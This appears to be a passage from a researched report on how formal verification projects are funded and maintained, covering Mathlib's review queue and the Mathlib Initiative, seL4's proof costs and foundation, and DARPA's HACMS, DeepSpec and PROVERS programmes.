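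Newcomers also get free teaching. A reviewer comments on their code line by line, and they needn't worry about breaking other people's proofs because automated checks would catch the problem. The community also spends a lot of time on the chat service Zulip. In a case study published by Zulip, which has an interest in the claim, the maintainer Robert Lewis says he can't imagine Slack handling a community of Lean's size.

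People also contribute to Mathlib for a more selfish reason, which is to avoid maintenance work. Anyone who keeps a project outside Mathlib has to update it every time Mathlib changes, but once the material is in the library, whoever makes a change that breaks it must fix it. The Archive of Formal Proofs attracts doctoral students with much the same promise, though getting material accepted into Mathlib takes more work.

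Mathlib gives people little reason to review contributions. Mizar and the Archive of Formal Proofs reward contributors with publications, whereas a Mathlib review only improves the library. Commelin compared maintainers to journal editors in 2022, and the career benefit is probably similar, in that colleagues notice the work but it rarely counts for as much as a paper. Most maintainers also have to teach, do administrative work or supervise students.

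The best evidence on how reviewing affects careers is indirect. Of the 28 maintainers whom the Lean community lists, 21 hold university or research posts or are doctoral students. Ten work at the Mathlib Initiative, the Lean FRO, Google DeepMind or Harmonic, an AI company that uses Lean; three of these also have a university post. People can clearly now get jobs using their skill with Lean, but it's harder to say how much reviewing contributed, because maintainers are chosen for being good at Lean already. Two of the nine reviewers appointed in September 2022, Anatole Dedecker and Jireh Loreaux, have since become maintainers, so reviewing can at least lead to more responsibility within the project.

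### The queue and the Mathlib Initiative

By August 2025 Mathlib had about 1,500 open pull requests. Most were not waiting for a reviewer, because some had gone back to their authors and others depended on unfinished work. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that runs programmes for donors, counted more than 400 in the review queue that summer. A few months later the queue was down to around 300, with a median wait of about two weeks.

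A pull request can wait two weeks with little harm, but large contributions go through several rounds of review, and some build on earlier ones that are still waiting. The queue also deters contributors. Someone who expects a two-month review may keep their work in a separate project, where it slowly stops compiling.

AI has added to reviewers' workload. Rothgang complains about pull requests that people generated with AI without understanding them, and about authors who use a language model to answer reviewers' comments. These contributors may mean well, but they take up the time of reviewers, who are in shortest supply. Mathlib's rules forbid AI-written comments and require authors to disclose AI-written code. Rothgang recommends Tau Ceti, a separate library written by AI systems, to those who simply want a large body of formal mathematics.

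The Mathlib Initiative is an attempt to pay for more reviewing. Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave it $5 million, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*. The initiative launched in September 2025 as a programme of Renaissance Philanthropy, which employs its staff. In Massot's (2025) thread, *Mathlib initiative announcement discussion*, Oliver Nash explained that such a programme can stay at Renaissance Philanthropy indefinitely or become an independent nonprofit. Patrick Massot considered the outside help with payroll, hiring and legal questions essential: "Nobody here is competent to do that or even willing to learn."

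Commelin directs the Initiative, Nash and Adam Topaz are senior managers, and Baanen and Bryan Gin-ge Chen are engineers. All five are maintainers. The first job advertisement, Renaissance Philanthropy's *Mathematical Research Engineer, Mathlib Initiative*, was for experienced reviewers to work one or two full days a week alongside an academic post, at $320 to $640 a day. At those rates, ten people working two days a week for 48 weeks would cost between $307,000 and $614,000 a year, before overheads. A $5 million gift can cover that. Finding ten suitable people may be harder, since applicants needed research-level mathematics and a record of reviewing for Mathlib, and many who qualified were already reviewing for free. A later advertisement, Renaissance Philanthropy's *Mathlib Initiative, Metaprogrammer*, offered $100,000 to $160,000 for a full-time developer of tactics and linters.

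### The first-year target

The Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap* covers October 2025 to September 2026. Besides reviewing, it includes better documentation, tools for extracting AI training data from Mathlib, and help for projects that depend on Mathlib. Like Rocq's packages, these projects end up using different versions of their dependencies, which makes them hard to combine. The Initiative planned to agree on common standards and build tools to coordinate updates.

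Its most specific promise was that by September 2026, 90% of review rounds would get a response in under a week. Response time is measured from when an author submits a pull request or finishes responding to comments until the next review. This is sensible because it excludes the time authors take, which reviewers can't control. But a pull request can meet the target in every round and still be slow to enter the library. Four rounds of six days each would add up to 24 days of waiting for reviewers.

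There seems to be no public figure showing whether the Initiative met the target, although it had planned to report these numbers quarterly. Other signs suggest that reviewing was still a problem. In *The Mathlib Initiative*, Commelin (January 2026) listed review times among the challenges of Mathlib's growth. On 13 May, the Lean community's *The mathlib review queue* still included a combinatorics contribution that, judging by its number, dated from about September 2025. One slow case is compatible with a 90% success rate, and its author may have caused much of the delay. In August, a month before the deadline, Rothgang told an audience in Berlin that Mathlib could grow only if it gained reviewers, and invited them to a reviewer training camp in January 2027.

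### A paid team with the library's name

The Initiative's name worried some people from the start. Commelin had promised that the maintainers would remain in charge of Mathlib. In September 2025 Chris Hughes quoted this promise in the announcement thread and replied that many people wouldn't understand the distinction. He argued that outsiders would assume the Initiative ran the library, because it would be the only legal entity with Mathlib in its name. A company wanting to fund or influence Mathlib would probably approach the Initiative first.

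Nobody answered Hughes directly in the thread. The next message came in late November, when Nash announced a public list where anyone could propose tasks for the Initiative. Its staff promised to consider every request but didn't promise to reply to each one. The list gives the community a way to say what it needs, but it does little about the confusion over the name.

The existing rules somewhat limit the Initiative's power over Mathlib. Its staff can merge a pull request only if they are maintainers, and the maintainers choose their own members. Six of the 28 maintainers are from the Initiative, even counting Rothgang, who lists it as a second affiliation. But those six can work on Mathlib during paid hours, while most of the others have lectures to give, so the six may come to do a disproportionate share of the reviewing.

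If Gerko's money runs out and nobody replaces it, Mathlib will probably slow down. Contributors will again have to wait for volunteers to find the time, and those volunteers will have a larger library to look after. Mathlib won't lose the people with authority over it, because most of them never depended on the Initiative for a salary.

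## seL4: from a government laboratory to a foundation

Most of Mathlib's maintainers have other jobs, so the library doesn't depend on one employer. The team that wrote and verified the seL4 microkernel worked for an Australian government laboratory, which decided in 2021 to stop paying them. A university, a foundation and a new company now share the work.

### What the kernel does and what its proof covers

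A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's most privileged mode, where a bug can damage anything else on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel kept small by leaving as much as possible to ordinary programs, and nearly all its device drivers run as such programs. The kernel still manages memory, interrupts, messages between programs, and threads (separate streams of instructions that take turns on the processor). A program can use an object, such as a block of memory, only if it holds a capability, a token that grants authority over that object.

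The proof that Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, announced connects three descriptions of the kernel. They differ in detail, as the choice of the next thread to run illustrates:

- The abstract specification describes what the kernel does. It allows the kernel to pick any thread that is ready, or to idle.
- The executable specification describes how. It picks the ready thread with the highest priority, lets equals take turns, and keeps a queue for each priority. The team generated it automatically from a prototype in the programming language Haskell.
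- The C code, which the team wrote by hand for speed, does the same with arrays and pointers.

The team proved that each description refines the one above it, meaning that it allows no behaviour the higher one forbids. The proof uses a relation R that links states of the C program to matching states of the specification. If R holds between a C state s and a specification state σ, and the C program moves from s to s′, the proof has to show that the specification allows a move from σ to some σ′ such that R holds between s′ and σ′. If this is true of every move, the C program always stays within the behaviour the specification allows.

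Most of the work is in proving the invariants that make such arguments possible. For example, the scheduler's queues repeat information in the threads' records, so the team had to prove that the two always agree. They proved more than 150 invariants in all, each for every kernel operation. As long as the assumptions about hardware, assembly code and start-up hold, the kernel therefore can't crash, follow a null pointer or get stuck in an endless loop, whatever system calls a malicious program makes.

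Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could call this a proof that the code has exactly the same bugs as the specification. They answer that the specification is a third as long as the C code and much easier to reason about. Later proofs connected the specification to properties that users care about. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes proofs of integrity (a program can't change data without authority) and confidentiality (it can't learn data without authority).

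Proving integrity took 7.4 person-months, because the team could prove it about the abstract specification and refinement guaranteed that it also held for the code. Confidentiality took 40.7 person-months because refinement doesn't preserve it. The abstract specification let the kernel pick any ready thread, so a kernel could satisfy it and still leak a secret bit by picking one thread when the bit was 0 and another when it was 1. The team had to remove such free choices from the specification and repair the existing proofs before they could finish.

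Users also have to set up their systems correctly. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, integrity requires that isolated components have no write access to each other, and confidentiality holds between groups of threads called domains, not between every pair of threads.

### What the first proof cost

The 2014 paper gives the effort for each part. Some figures come from weekly records, and others, including those for the original proof, are rough estimates.

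| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Reusable tools, libraries and proof automation | 9 |
| Specifications and correctness proof for seL4 itself | 11.5 |
| Proof of a faster route for messages | 0.4 |
| Integrity and confidentiality | 4.1 |
| Proof that the compiled code matches the C | 2 |
| Formal model for setting up systems correctly | 2 |

The original correctness proof of seL4 took about nine times as much effort as developing the kernel, and 44% of that effort went into tools that other projects could reuse. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, and the proof had 200,000 lines of Isabelle. By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines. Lewis (2024) put the proof at more than a million lines.

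Klein and colleagues put the cost of the kernel and its first proof at $362 per line of code, which comes to about $3.1 million, or $139,000 per person-year. They forecast that verifying a new kernel of this kind with the same methods would take 6 person-years, for a total of 8 including the programming but not maintenance. That total is only twice what a standard cost model predicts for an ordinary kernel of the same size.

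The 2009 seL4 paper gave the industry's rule of thumb for conventional security certification as $10,000 per line, or $87 million for seL4. A 2014 footnote calls this an "embarrassing typo" for $1,000 per line, which reduces the total to $8.7 million. That is still more than the verified kernel cost, but less than three times as much.

Student projects and an early port to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code, and verification uncovered another 144, many of them simple. For example, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but one piece of code checked for zero.

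### A small change and a large one

Once the team had proved the C code correct, they no longer had to fix implementation bugs in it. But any other change to the kernel can break the proof, and the number of changed lines is a poor predictor of how much work the repair will take.

In the small example, the team added a system call (a program's request to the kernel) that runs a fixed sequence of existing calls. Designing and programming it took a day, and updating the proof took less than a week. Each call in the sequence already had a proof that it preserved the kernel's invariants, and the new call didn't interact with other features in a complicated way.

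In the large example, the team added reply capabilities so that programs could answer messages faster. The kernel creates a reply capability when a program receives a message and deletes it as soon as the program has replied. The change affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, or 17% of the original proof effort.

The reason is that creating or deleting a capability is safe only under many conditions. The kernel had previously done both in a few controlled places, but now it did them in the middle of sending messages. The team had to prove those conditions on many new paths through the code, and some did not hold. They then had to add special cases or change the invariants, and a changed invariant must be proved again for the entire kernel.

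Among other changes, small optimisations that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. A redesign of the scheduler took 9 person-months. Before the first proof was complete, adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took 1.5 to 2 person-years.

The largest feature since then is support for mixed-criticality systems (MCS), in which vital and less important software share a processor. With MCS, the kernel treats time as a resource to hand out, like memory. McInerney (2024), in *seL4 verification*, says MCS adds only about 15% to the code, and gives an example of why it is hard to verify. A thread receives its time in instalments. The next instalment must be at least twice the kernel's worst-case running time, and if it is smaller, the kernel merges it with later ones until it is large enough. To prove that this loop ends, the team needed a new invariant that every thread's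 total budget is at least that minimum. They then had to prove that nothing in the kernel violates it.

AI should reduce some of this work. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system that proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4. The benchmark provides the theorems, whereas much of the work on reply capabilities was finding out which statements were still true. AI systems may learn to do that too, but the benchmark doesn't measure it.

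### Four homes in twelve years

Gernot Heiser, a professor at UNSW Sydney, founded the seL4 team at NICTA, a research centre funded by the Australian government. The team finished seL4's correctness proof on 29 July 2009, when they removed the last "sorry", Isabelle's placeholder for a missing proof. Exactly five years later, the code and proofs became open source, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. This later allowed users and former employees to carry on the work without the owners' permission.

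Data61, the digital arm of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, succeeded NICTA as the team's employer. In April 2020 Data61 set up the seL4 Foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2020) agreed to host. The other founding members were UNSW and four companies. A statement in CSIRO's *seL4 developers create open source foundation* promised "a sustainable, long-term trajectory for seL4."

About a year later, Data61 dropped the team in a restructuring that affected up to 70 staff, as CSIRO moved towards new priorities, including AI. iTnews' *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline* reported that about a dozen people remained, and Heiser said there had been "zero notice". He estimated that the team had already lost more than half its members in the previous twelve months, along with some skills that would be hard to replace.

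The seL4 Foundation had too little money to keep the team employed. In its first year it had received $16,380 in membership fees, enough to employ one senior engineer for a little over a month. UNSW's computing school paid the team for six months, which gave Heiser time to look for contracts. The foundation appealed for donations to keep releases and testing going.

Alarm at Data61's decision also led users to contribute money. The seL4 Foundation's *Minutes of the 5th Meeting of the seL4 Board* (2021) record a strong reaction from the community and a rush of membership applications, two at the highest level. Employees of two companies, Kry10 and HENSOLDT Cyber, were reviewing many of the proposed code changes. Meanwhile, the test servers were moving from CSIRO to UNSW, so for a time developers were less able to check changes before accepting them.

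The team then split, and Heiser's group at UNSW continued with research and operating system development. The leaders of the verification work, including June Andronick and Gerwin Klein (who also co-founded the Archive of Formal Proofs), started Proofcraft, which sells verification services. Proofcraft now produces most new seL4 proofs. The people who understood the old proofs therefore still work on them, and money alone couldn't have replaced their knowledge later.

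### Who runs the foundation and what members pay

The foundation has separate bodies for business and technical decisions. A board approves the budget, protects the seL4 name and deals with outside organisations. A technical committee decides on technical matters and on releases. Its members are the people with authority to change the code and others whom the board approves.

The seL4 Foundation's *Key Principles*, the plan for its launch, gave each premium member a seat on the board. The other paying members share one, the chair of the technical committee has one, and Data61's team had three. The plan also made that team a "permanent premium member", but this status ended when Data61 stopped supporting the team. The team's three seats now belong to the founders. In October 2024 the board extended the terms of Heiser, Andronick and Klein to March 2030, with all three abstaining, according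 to the seL4 Foundation's *Minutes of the 12th Meeting of the seL4 Board* (2024).

Until the end of 2025, members also had to join the Linux Foundation and pay it a separate fee. In *seL4 Foundation Update*, Andronick proposed replacing both with a single fee in Swiss francs (a franc was worth about $1.23 at the time):

| Member | seL4 fee | Linux Foundation fee | Proposed single fee |
|---|---|---|---|
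| Premium | $100,000 | $5,000 to $20,000 | CHF 100,000 |
| 5,000 employees or more | $30,000 | $20,000 | CHF 35,000 |
| 500 to 4,999 | $20,000 | $15,000 | CHF 20,000 |
| 100 to 499 | $10,000 | $10,000 | CHF 10,000 |
| 21 to 99 | $3,000 | $5,000 | CHF 4,000 |
| Up to 20 | $3,000 | $5,000 | CHF 2,500 |

Governments, nonprofits and open source projects can join free as associates but have no vote.

Under the old arrangement, a small company that wanted to support seL4 also had to join the Linux Foundation, and paid more to it than to seL4. The Linux Foundation also kept 9% of the seL4 fees for administration. Few seL4 members had any other reason to belong to the Linux Foundation, so Andronick thought the requirement was driving members away from seL4. In late 2025 the seL4 Foundation became an independent Swiss association, legally named seL4 International. Its complaint about the Linux Foundation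 was the price, whereas Isabelle's developers worried that the Linux Foundation would interfere with them.

### How many proof engineers the fees would pay for

In 2024 the seL4 Foundation expected $336,700 in membership fees. The foundation's *DRAFT Minutes of the 14th Meeting of the seL4 Board* (2025) gives a figure of $250,250 for 2025. The loss of one premium member would explain the drop, since a premium fee was worth $91,000 after the 9% charge. The board lists support this explanation, since by elimination three people represented premium members in 2024 and two did in late 2025.

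In 2021 the board budgeted $16,000 for a tenth of a senior UNSW employee's time for a year, or $160,000 for a full-time position. At that rate the 2025 fees would pay for 1.6 senior engineers, and fewer at today's salaries. Working only on verification, those engineers could re-verify one or two changes as invasive as reply capabilities each year.

The foundation's 2025 budget was $453,600, well above its income, because it was spending money saved in earlier years. The largest item was a $120,000 contract for technical and community support, followed by $90,000 for the annual conference, $80,850 for a coordinator and $80,000 for a second support contract. Andronick's part-time post as chief executive cost $46,200, and computers and their upkeep cost $19,000.

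The budget included no money for a proof engineer. If the foundation had cancelled both support contracts and changed nothing else, it would have had about $45,000 left from fees and conference income, a little over a quarter of the cost of hiring one.

### Who pays for new proofs

Proofcraft's customers usually want a verified version of seL4 for a particular processor or with a particular feature. Kolanski, Andronick and Klein (2022), in *seL4 verification roadmap*, joke that the combination they ask for is usually one that "we don't have in stock". Their slides, along with later ones and the board's minutes, name the sponsors:

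| Proofs | Sponsors |
|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm processors | NICTA, DARPA, the US Army and the US Air Force |
| 64-bit x86 | DARPA |
| 64-bit RISC-V | HENSOLDT Cyber and the UNSW team |
| 64-bit Arm | NCSC |
| Extending the proofs to more Arm boards | DARPA |
| MCS | HENSOLDT Cyber, the US Department of Homeland Security and the seL4 Foundation, later DARPA |
| Processors with several cores | NCSC |

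DARPA is the US military's research agency and also used seL4 in its helicopter tests. NCSC is Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The foundation appears only once, as one of several sponsors of MCS.

Proofs are delayed until someone needs them enough to pay for them. In June 2019, Gernot Heiser replied to a question about the roadmap on the project's mailing list. He wrote that the team also wanted to complete the RISC-V proofs and redo the whole chain for 64-bit Arm, but had no funding and so "no idea when they might happen." NCSC later paid for the Arm work, and Proofcraft completed the last of the Arm security proofs in the second half of 2026, seven years after Heiser's message. By then, 64-bit Arm had become one of the most common types of processor.

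Progress has been faster since DARPA and NCSC began funding the work steadily. In 2024, 18 of 32 hardware configurations had proofs. By September 2025, every supported Arm platform had at least some proofs. In 2026, Proofcraft finished the correctness proof for MCS on RISC-V and is now adapting it to 64-bit Arm with DARPA funding. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules a proof for multicore machines, with a separate copy of the kernel on each core, for the third quarter of 2028.

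Some gaps in seL4's verification still have no scheduled completion date. In 2022 Kolanski and colleagues listed further proofs that needed funding, including security proofs for MCS and a proof that the compiled code on 64-bit Arm matches the C. The roadmap includes only functional correctness for MCS and omits the proof for compiled code on 64-bit Arm. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists that kind of proof only for 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V, so users of the 64-bit Arm version still have to trust their compiler. No verified configuration covers the hardware that restricts which memory a device can access, according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*.

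Unverified parts need ordinary security work, and AI is now helping with that. For version 17.0.0, released in the second half of 2026, developers audited code outside the proofs and fixed problems in unverified configurations. seL4 News credits the AI company Anthropic with reporting some of these problems.

### Do members pay for upkeep?

Members' fees help pay for the servers that recheck the proofs after every change to the code, and for people to answer questions, review contributions and prepare releases. Users who pay nothing benefit just as much from most of this, so members aren't simply buying what they need. The surge of membership applications in 2021 suggests that some companies joined because they were afraid of losing the maintainers.

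The servers show developers when a proof has failed, but repairing it takes someone with years of training, and the foundation has no budget for that person. Proofcraft probably does much of this work under its contracts for new proofs. If so, upkeep depends on a steady supply of new projects, and a year without a large government contract would be a problem even if the foundation lost no members.

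New proofs also add to the maintenance work. Kolanski and colleagues point out that any change to the kernel requires updates to the proofs for every verified configuration it affects. A sponsor pays once to add a processor, but the maintainers must then maintain its proof indefinitely. Proofcraft is trying to limit this work by separating the parts of the proof that depend on the processor from the parts all versions can share.

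The voting rules don't reflect who pays for verification. NCSC has funded some of the most important recent proofs, plus the new website and documentation, but as an associate it has no vote and owes no fee. Three of the six board members in November 2025 were founders, and two of those run Proofcraft, the company that does most of the proof work. Andronick is chief executive of both Proofcraft and the foundation. The foundation records these conflicts openly in its minutes, and they would be hard to avoid when so few people can do the work. Still, a new sponsor would struggle to find someone independent to judge what the proofs should cost.

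Regulation could bring in more paying users. Andronick proposed adding formal verification to the operating system standard for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from December 2027. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), earlier drafts didn't mention formal verification, so the maker of a verified system would have had to produce weaker kinds of evidence as well. The drafters accepted all three of Andronick's proposals, covering correctness, integrity and confidentiality, but had not yet finalised the standard. If the changes survive, a manufacturer could use seL4's proofs to help show that its product complies, and would then have a commercial reason to keep the proofs up to date.

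## HACMS and DeepSpec: verification by government research programme

DARPA, the US military research agency that paid for many of seL4's proofs, also tested the kernel publicly in flight. In February 2017 an autonomous helicopter flew near Mesa, Arizona, while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) reports that the attack took over some subsystems but could not affect the aircraft's safe operation. The flight came at the end of High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a DARPA programme of about five years that Britain's Safeguarded AI programme treats as a precedent.

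### How a DARPA programme works

DARPA has no laboratories of its own. It hires programme managers from universities and industry for a few years each. A manager picks a problem, invites companies and universities to compete for contracts, and can drop the effort at its planned end date.

The first manager of HACMS was Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist. She presented the plan to possible bidders on 21 February 2012, according to the agenda in DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)* (2012). John Launchbury and Raymond Richards also managed the programme, according to Galois' *HACMS Receives Prestigious DARPA “Game Changer” Award*. Galois, a software company that Launchbury founded, was one of the main contractors.

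*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes three 18-month phases. At the end of each, the contractors had to hand working vehicles to a "Red Team" of professional penetration testers, who checked whether each vehicle still did its job and how hard it was to attack. Contractors who had competed for places therefore had to make their tools work together on the same vehicle by a fixed date.

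The budget for HACMS rose from $8.3 million in fiscal year 2012 to about $24 million a year in 2014 and 2015, then fell to $20.5 million in 2016, $13.0 million in 2017 and nothing in 2018. These figures come from DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2013), its 2014 and 2015 editions, and DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017). The total is roughly $106 million, although the amounts for 2015 and 2017 are estimates from partway through the year. That is 34 times the cost of seL4 and its first proof, but it paid for work on four vehicles and for many new tools.

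### Three rounds of attack

The vehicles were a quadcopter, a helicopter, an unmanned ground vehicle and an American-built car. Fisher and colleagues give detailed results for the two aircraft. The quadcopter's software was open source, so every research team could work on it. The helicopter was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, which can carry two pilots. Fisher explains in *DARPA’s HACMS Program* that only Boeing's engineers had access to it. Researchers tested their methods on the quadcopter, and Boeing then applied them to the helicopter.

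The Red Team had six weeks for each test, with all the source code and design documents. It had to attack remotely, and attacks on the hardware were out of scope. Before anyone had changed the software, the team found serious vulnerabilities in all four vehicles. It took control of the quadcopter in flight, and it could have crashed the Little Bird or sent it anywhere.

In the first phase, researchers replaced most of the quadcopter's software, writing about 80,000 lines of what they called high-assurance code. Much of it was in Ivory, a language that Galois designed to rule out memory errors, which attackers often exploit. The researchers proved that the quadcopter would ignore any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. They also proved that its motor controller would eventually act on every valid message that arrived. This second proof doesn't cover jamming, because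 a jammed message doesn't arrive. The new quadcopter could do slightly less than the old one, since only about 80% of its GPS waypoint navigation worked, but the Red Team could not break into it.

The second phase was more realistic, because aircraft carry a lot of software that nobody is going to verify. The researchers put an ordinary Linux system, with a camera program and Wi-Fi, on the quadcopter's mission computer, which handles communications and flight plans, and used seL4 to isolate Linux from the critical code. This time the Red Team also received administrator access to Linux, as though an earlier attack had succeeded. The team destroyed the camera program while the quadcopter was flying, but in six weeks it never got out of the Linux partition or disturbed the flight. The Little Bird flew with HACMS software 18 months ahead of schedule, and its safety pilot noticed no difference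 in handling.

The third phase dealt with dishonest insiders and suppliers. Researchers added a geofence, a program that overrides other commands to keep the aircraft inside a set area. In the final demonstration, neither malware from a maintenance worker nor malware already inside a camera could make the Little Bird leave that area. Two test pilots were on board (DARPA, 2025).

These tests are better evidence than most security demonstrations. There was a baseline, the attackers knew the design, and their access improved as the programme went on. Attackers also aren't bound by a proof's assumptions, so they can find mistakes that a proof checker never would. Still, the tests show only that a team of attackers failed within six weeks under agreed rules, and the main published accounts come from people who managed the programme or worked for it. DARPA said in 2025 that nobody had hacked the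 system to this day, but it didn't say who was still trying, which makes the claim weaker evidence.

### What the researchers proved and what they only contained

The attacks failed even though most of the helicopter's software had no proof of correctness. The accounts by Fisher and colleagues and by Klein and colleagues give this picture of the Little Bird, somewhat simplified:

| Part | Reason to trust it |
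|---|---|
| seL4 | Proof that the C code meets its specification and keeps partitions apart |
| Program that sets up the partitions at start-up | Proof about a precise model of the program, but not about its code |
| Code for messages between partitions | Generated automatically, with proofs for one of three kinds of connection |
| Geofence and landing detection | Proof of functional correctness |
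| Communications, encryption and mission management | Written in Ivory, which prevents memory errors but doesn't ensure correct behaviour |
| Network software | Ordinary C, written with care |
| Camera and Wi-Fi on Linux | None, but seL4 contains them |

The argument that these parts together made the aircraft secure was informal. For example, an attacker who took over the network software could alter or add messages, but the aircraft would reject them because the real messages were encrypted. Nobody therefore had to verify the network software to be confident that only authorised commands reached the flight computer.

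Boeing's engineers, who weren't verification specialists, did most of the conversion. They first ran the existing mission software unchanged in a virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security in itself, but it let them split the software into several virtual machines with narrow connections between them. They then rewrote the most critical parts as small programs that run directly on seL4. They left the camera and Wi-Fi software on Linux because replacing it would have taken more effort than it was worth.

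Containment works for a camera because the helicopter can fly safely without it. A compromised camera can still send false data to the mission manager, which has to check what it receives. An AI system could replace the camera in this design, and seL4 would stop it from tampering with other programs. But people usually want to act on an AI system's output, and many outputs have no simple check like the geofence, which tests whether the aircraft is inside the permitted area.

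### Who kept the tools

DARPA promised that its HACMS programme would produce public tools, combined into a "high-assurance software workbench" for both military and commercial developers. DARPA now reports that the tools are public and that parts of government and industry have adopted them. It is harder to find out who maintains them.

seL4 did best. It had its own team before HACMS began, and later a foundation and a company took over the work. Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota produced AGREE and Resolute, which help engineers reason about a whole system from a model of its components. Rockwell Collins is now part of Collins Aerospace, which is still working on high-assurance systems for DARPA. Galois created Ivory and a companion language, Tower, and the quadcopter's code is available under an open source licence. The seL4 team also wrote eChronos, a small operating system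 for simpler processors. There seems to be no public record of anyone receiving money specifically to maintain Ivory, Tower or eChronos after HACMS.

When a programme ends, DARPA usually starts another. In the same budget that dropped HACMS, it requested $17.0 million for Cyber Assured Systems Engineering, which was to build on HACMS technology. A contractor can keep a tool working this way only by making it useful for the next programme's research goals, much as Proofcraft probably repairs old seL4 proofs under contracts for new proofs.

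DARPA planned for other users. During the third phase it paid for studies of how HACMS tools could help with ground robots, satellites, ships' control systems and networked weapons. Each study produced a report, and some also produced a prototype. Fisher and colleagues hoped that military buyers would start to require proofs in their contracts. Companies would then have to learn how to produce them, and could use the same skills on civilian products such as pacemakers.

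If that had happened, the tools would have had customers with a reason to maintain them. But in June 2025 Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Fisher, who had by then returned to DARPA as a director, thought defence companies had the tools they needed and were still well behind in adopting them. So publishing good tools, even after a famous demonstration, wasn't enough to create demand for them.

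### DeepSpec: joining up other people's proofs

DeepSpec, short for "the science of deep specification", had about a tenth of HACMS's budget. The US National Science Foundation provided $10 million over five years through its Expeditions in Computing scheme, according to slides from DeepSpec (2016). The researchers were at Princeton, Yale, MIT and the University of Pennsylvania. They already had verified components of their own or worked on other people's, and they wanted to connect them.

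Suppose someone has written a program in C and wants to be sure about the machine code that finally runs. Two of the components that DeepSpec wanted to connect can each help with part of this:

1. Verifiable C, from Andrew Appel's group at Princeton, lets its users prove that everything the C program can do satisfies a specification.
2. CompCert, a verified compiler by Xavier Leroy at Inria in France, has a proof that the machine code does only what the C program could do.
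3. Together, these imply that everything the machine code can do satisfies the specification.

Step 3 follows only if both proofs use the same definition of C. For instance, if their definitions differed on what happens when a number grows too large, both proofs could be valid without step 3 following from them.

DeepSpec therefore wanted specifications with four properties. They should be formal, meaning that the notation has a precise meaning, and rich enough to describe complicated behaviour in detail. They should be "live", meaning that a computer checks that the code meets them. And they should be "two-sided", meaning that the people who build a component prove that it meets the specification, and the people who use the component rely on the same specification in their own proofs. An error in the definition of C would then probably cause trouble for at least one side.

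The plan also included CertiKOS, a verified operating system kernel from Zhong Shao's group at Yale. It is written in C and offers an interface to other programs. The National Science Foundation's summary of the award lists compilers, operating systems, program analysis tools and processor designs as the pieces to connect. In their *Position paper*, Appel, Beringer and colleagues looked forward to large verified systems built routinely from smaller components that many projects share. Provable AI safety would need systems built in much the same way.

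It is hard to tell how much of this DeepSpec achieved. Its website now describes the project in the past tense, but proving systems correct from end to end still as an "ambitious goal". This suggests that the researchers had connected at most some of the parts when the grant ended.

The individual components were less at risk than the proofs connecting them. CompCert, for example, was already sold commercially. A connecting proof depends on the components on both sides, so a change to either can break it, and the team that made the change may have no use for the proof. There seems to be no public account of who now repairs DeepSpec's connecting proofs.

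DeepSpec may have had more lasting effects through teaching. The project promised a curriculum in specification and verification for software engineers, and students and postdocs at the participating universities worked on the project. This matters because the field had few experts. Fisher and colleagues quote a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 worldwide.

HACMS contractors had to deliver an aircraft every 18 months, so they used Ivory and containment where a full proof would have taken too long. DeepSpec's researchers could aim for complete proofs because no customer was waiting to use the result. Neither grant made anyone responsible for keeping the finished work compatible with later versions of its parts.

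### PROVERS: proofs for ordinary engineers to repair

DARPA's PROVERS programme, short for Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems, deals with upkeep more directly. In announcing it, DARPA (2023) argued that formal methods were reaching a tipping point at which they would become practical for software engineers without special training. PROVERS is meant to help these engineers design software that is easy to verify, and to reduce the work of repairing proofs after a change. That work can be considerable even when the change to the code is small, as it was when adding reply capabilities to seL4.

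DARPA's *PROVERS* describes a 42-month programme in three phases. The programme follows an earlier project, PEARLS, that used machine learning to generate and maintain proofs. As in HACMS, a red team attacks the results. PROVERS also has a separate federally funded research centre to measure them, so the contractors don't have to evaluate their own work.

Each team that builds tools works with a team that has a real system to try them on. DARPA's *Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2023) warns that the system in the second phase may be classified, and the toolmakers would then need security clearances. Classification would make the test more realistic for the military, but outsiders could learn less from it and would find it harder to take over the work.

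The contractors on DARPA's PROVERS programme include BAE Systems and a group at Carnegie Mellon University. *DARPA Awards FAST Labs $6m PROVERS Contract* (Joint Forces, 2024) reported the BAE contract. Collins Aerospace leads another project, which Cofer presented in *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)* (2024). The project's stated objectives include having traditional software developers build and maintain high-assurance systems.

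By May 2026 the Collins project had brought in language models. Collins Aerospace (2026) proposes using them to write architectural models of a system, specifications for the programs that read its data, and code in memory-safe languages. Engineers would then check these with formal verification, inspection and testing. The company argues that people will find high-level descriptions easier to understand and maintain than code alone. This approach depends heavily on inspection, because a proof can't reveal that a language model has written the wrong specification.

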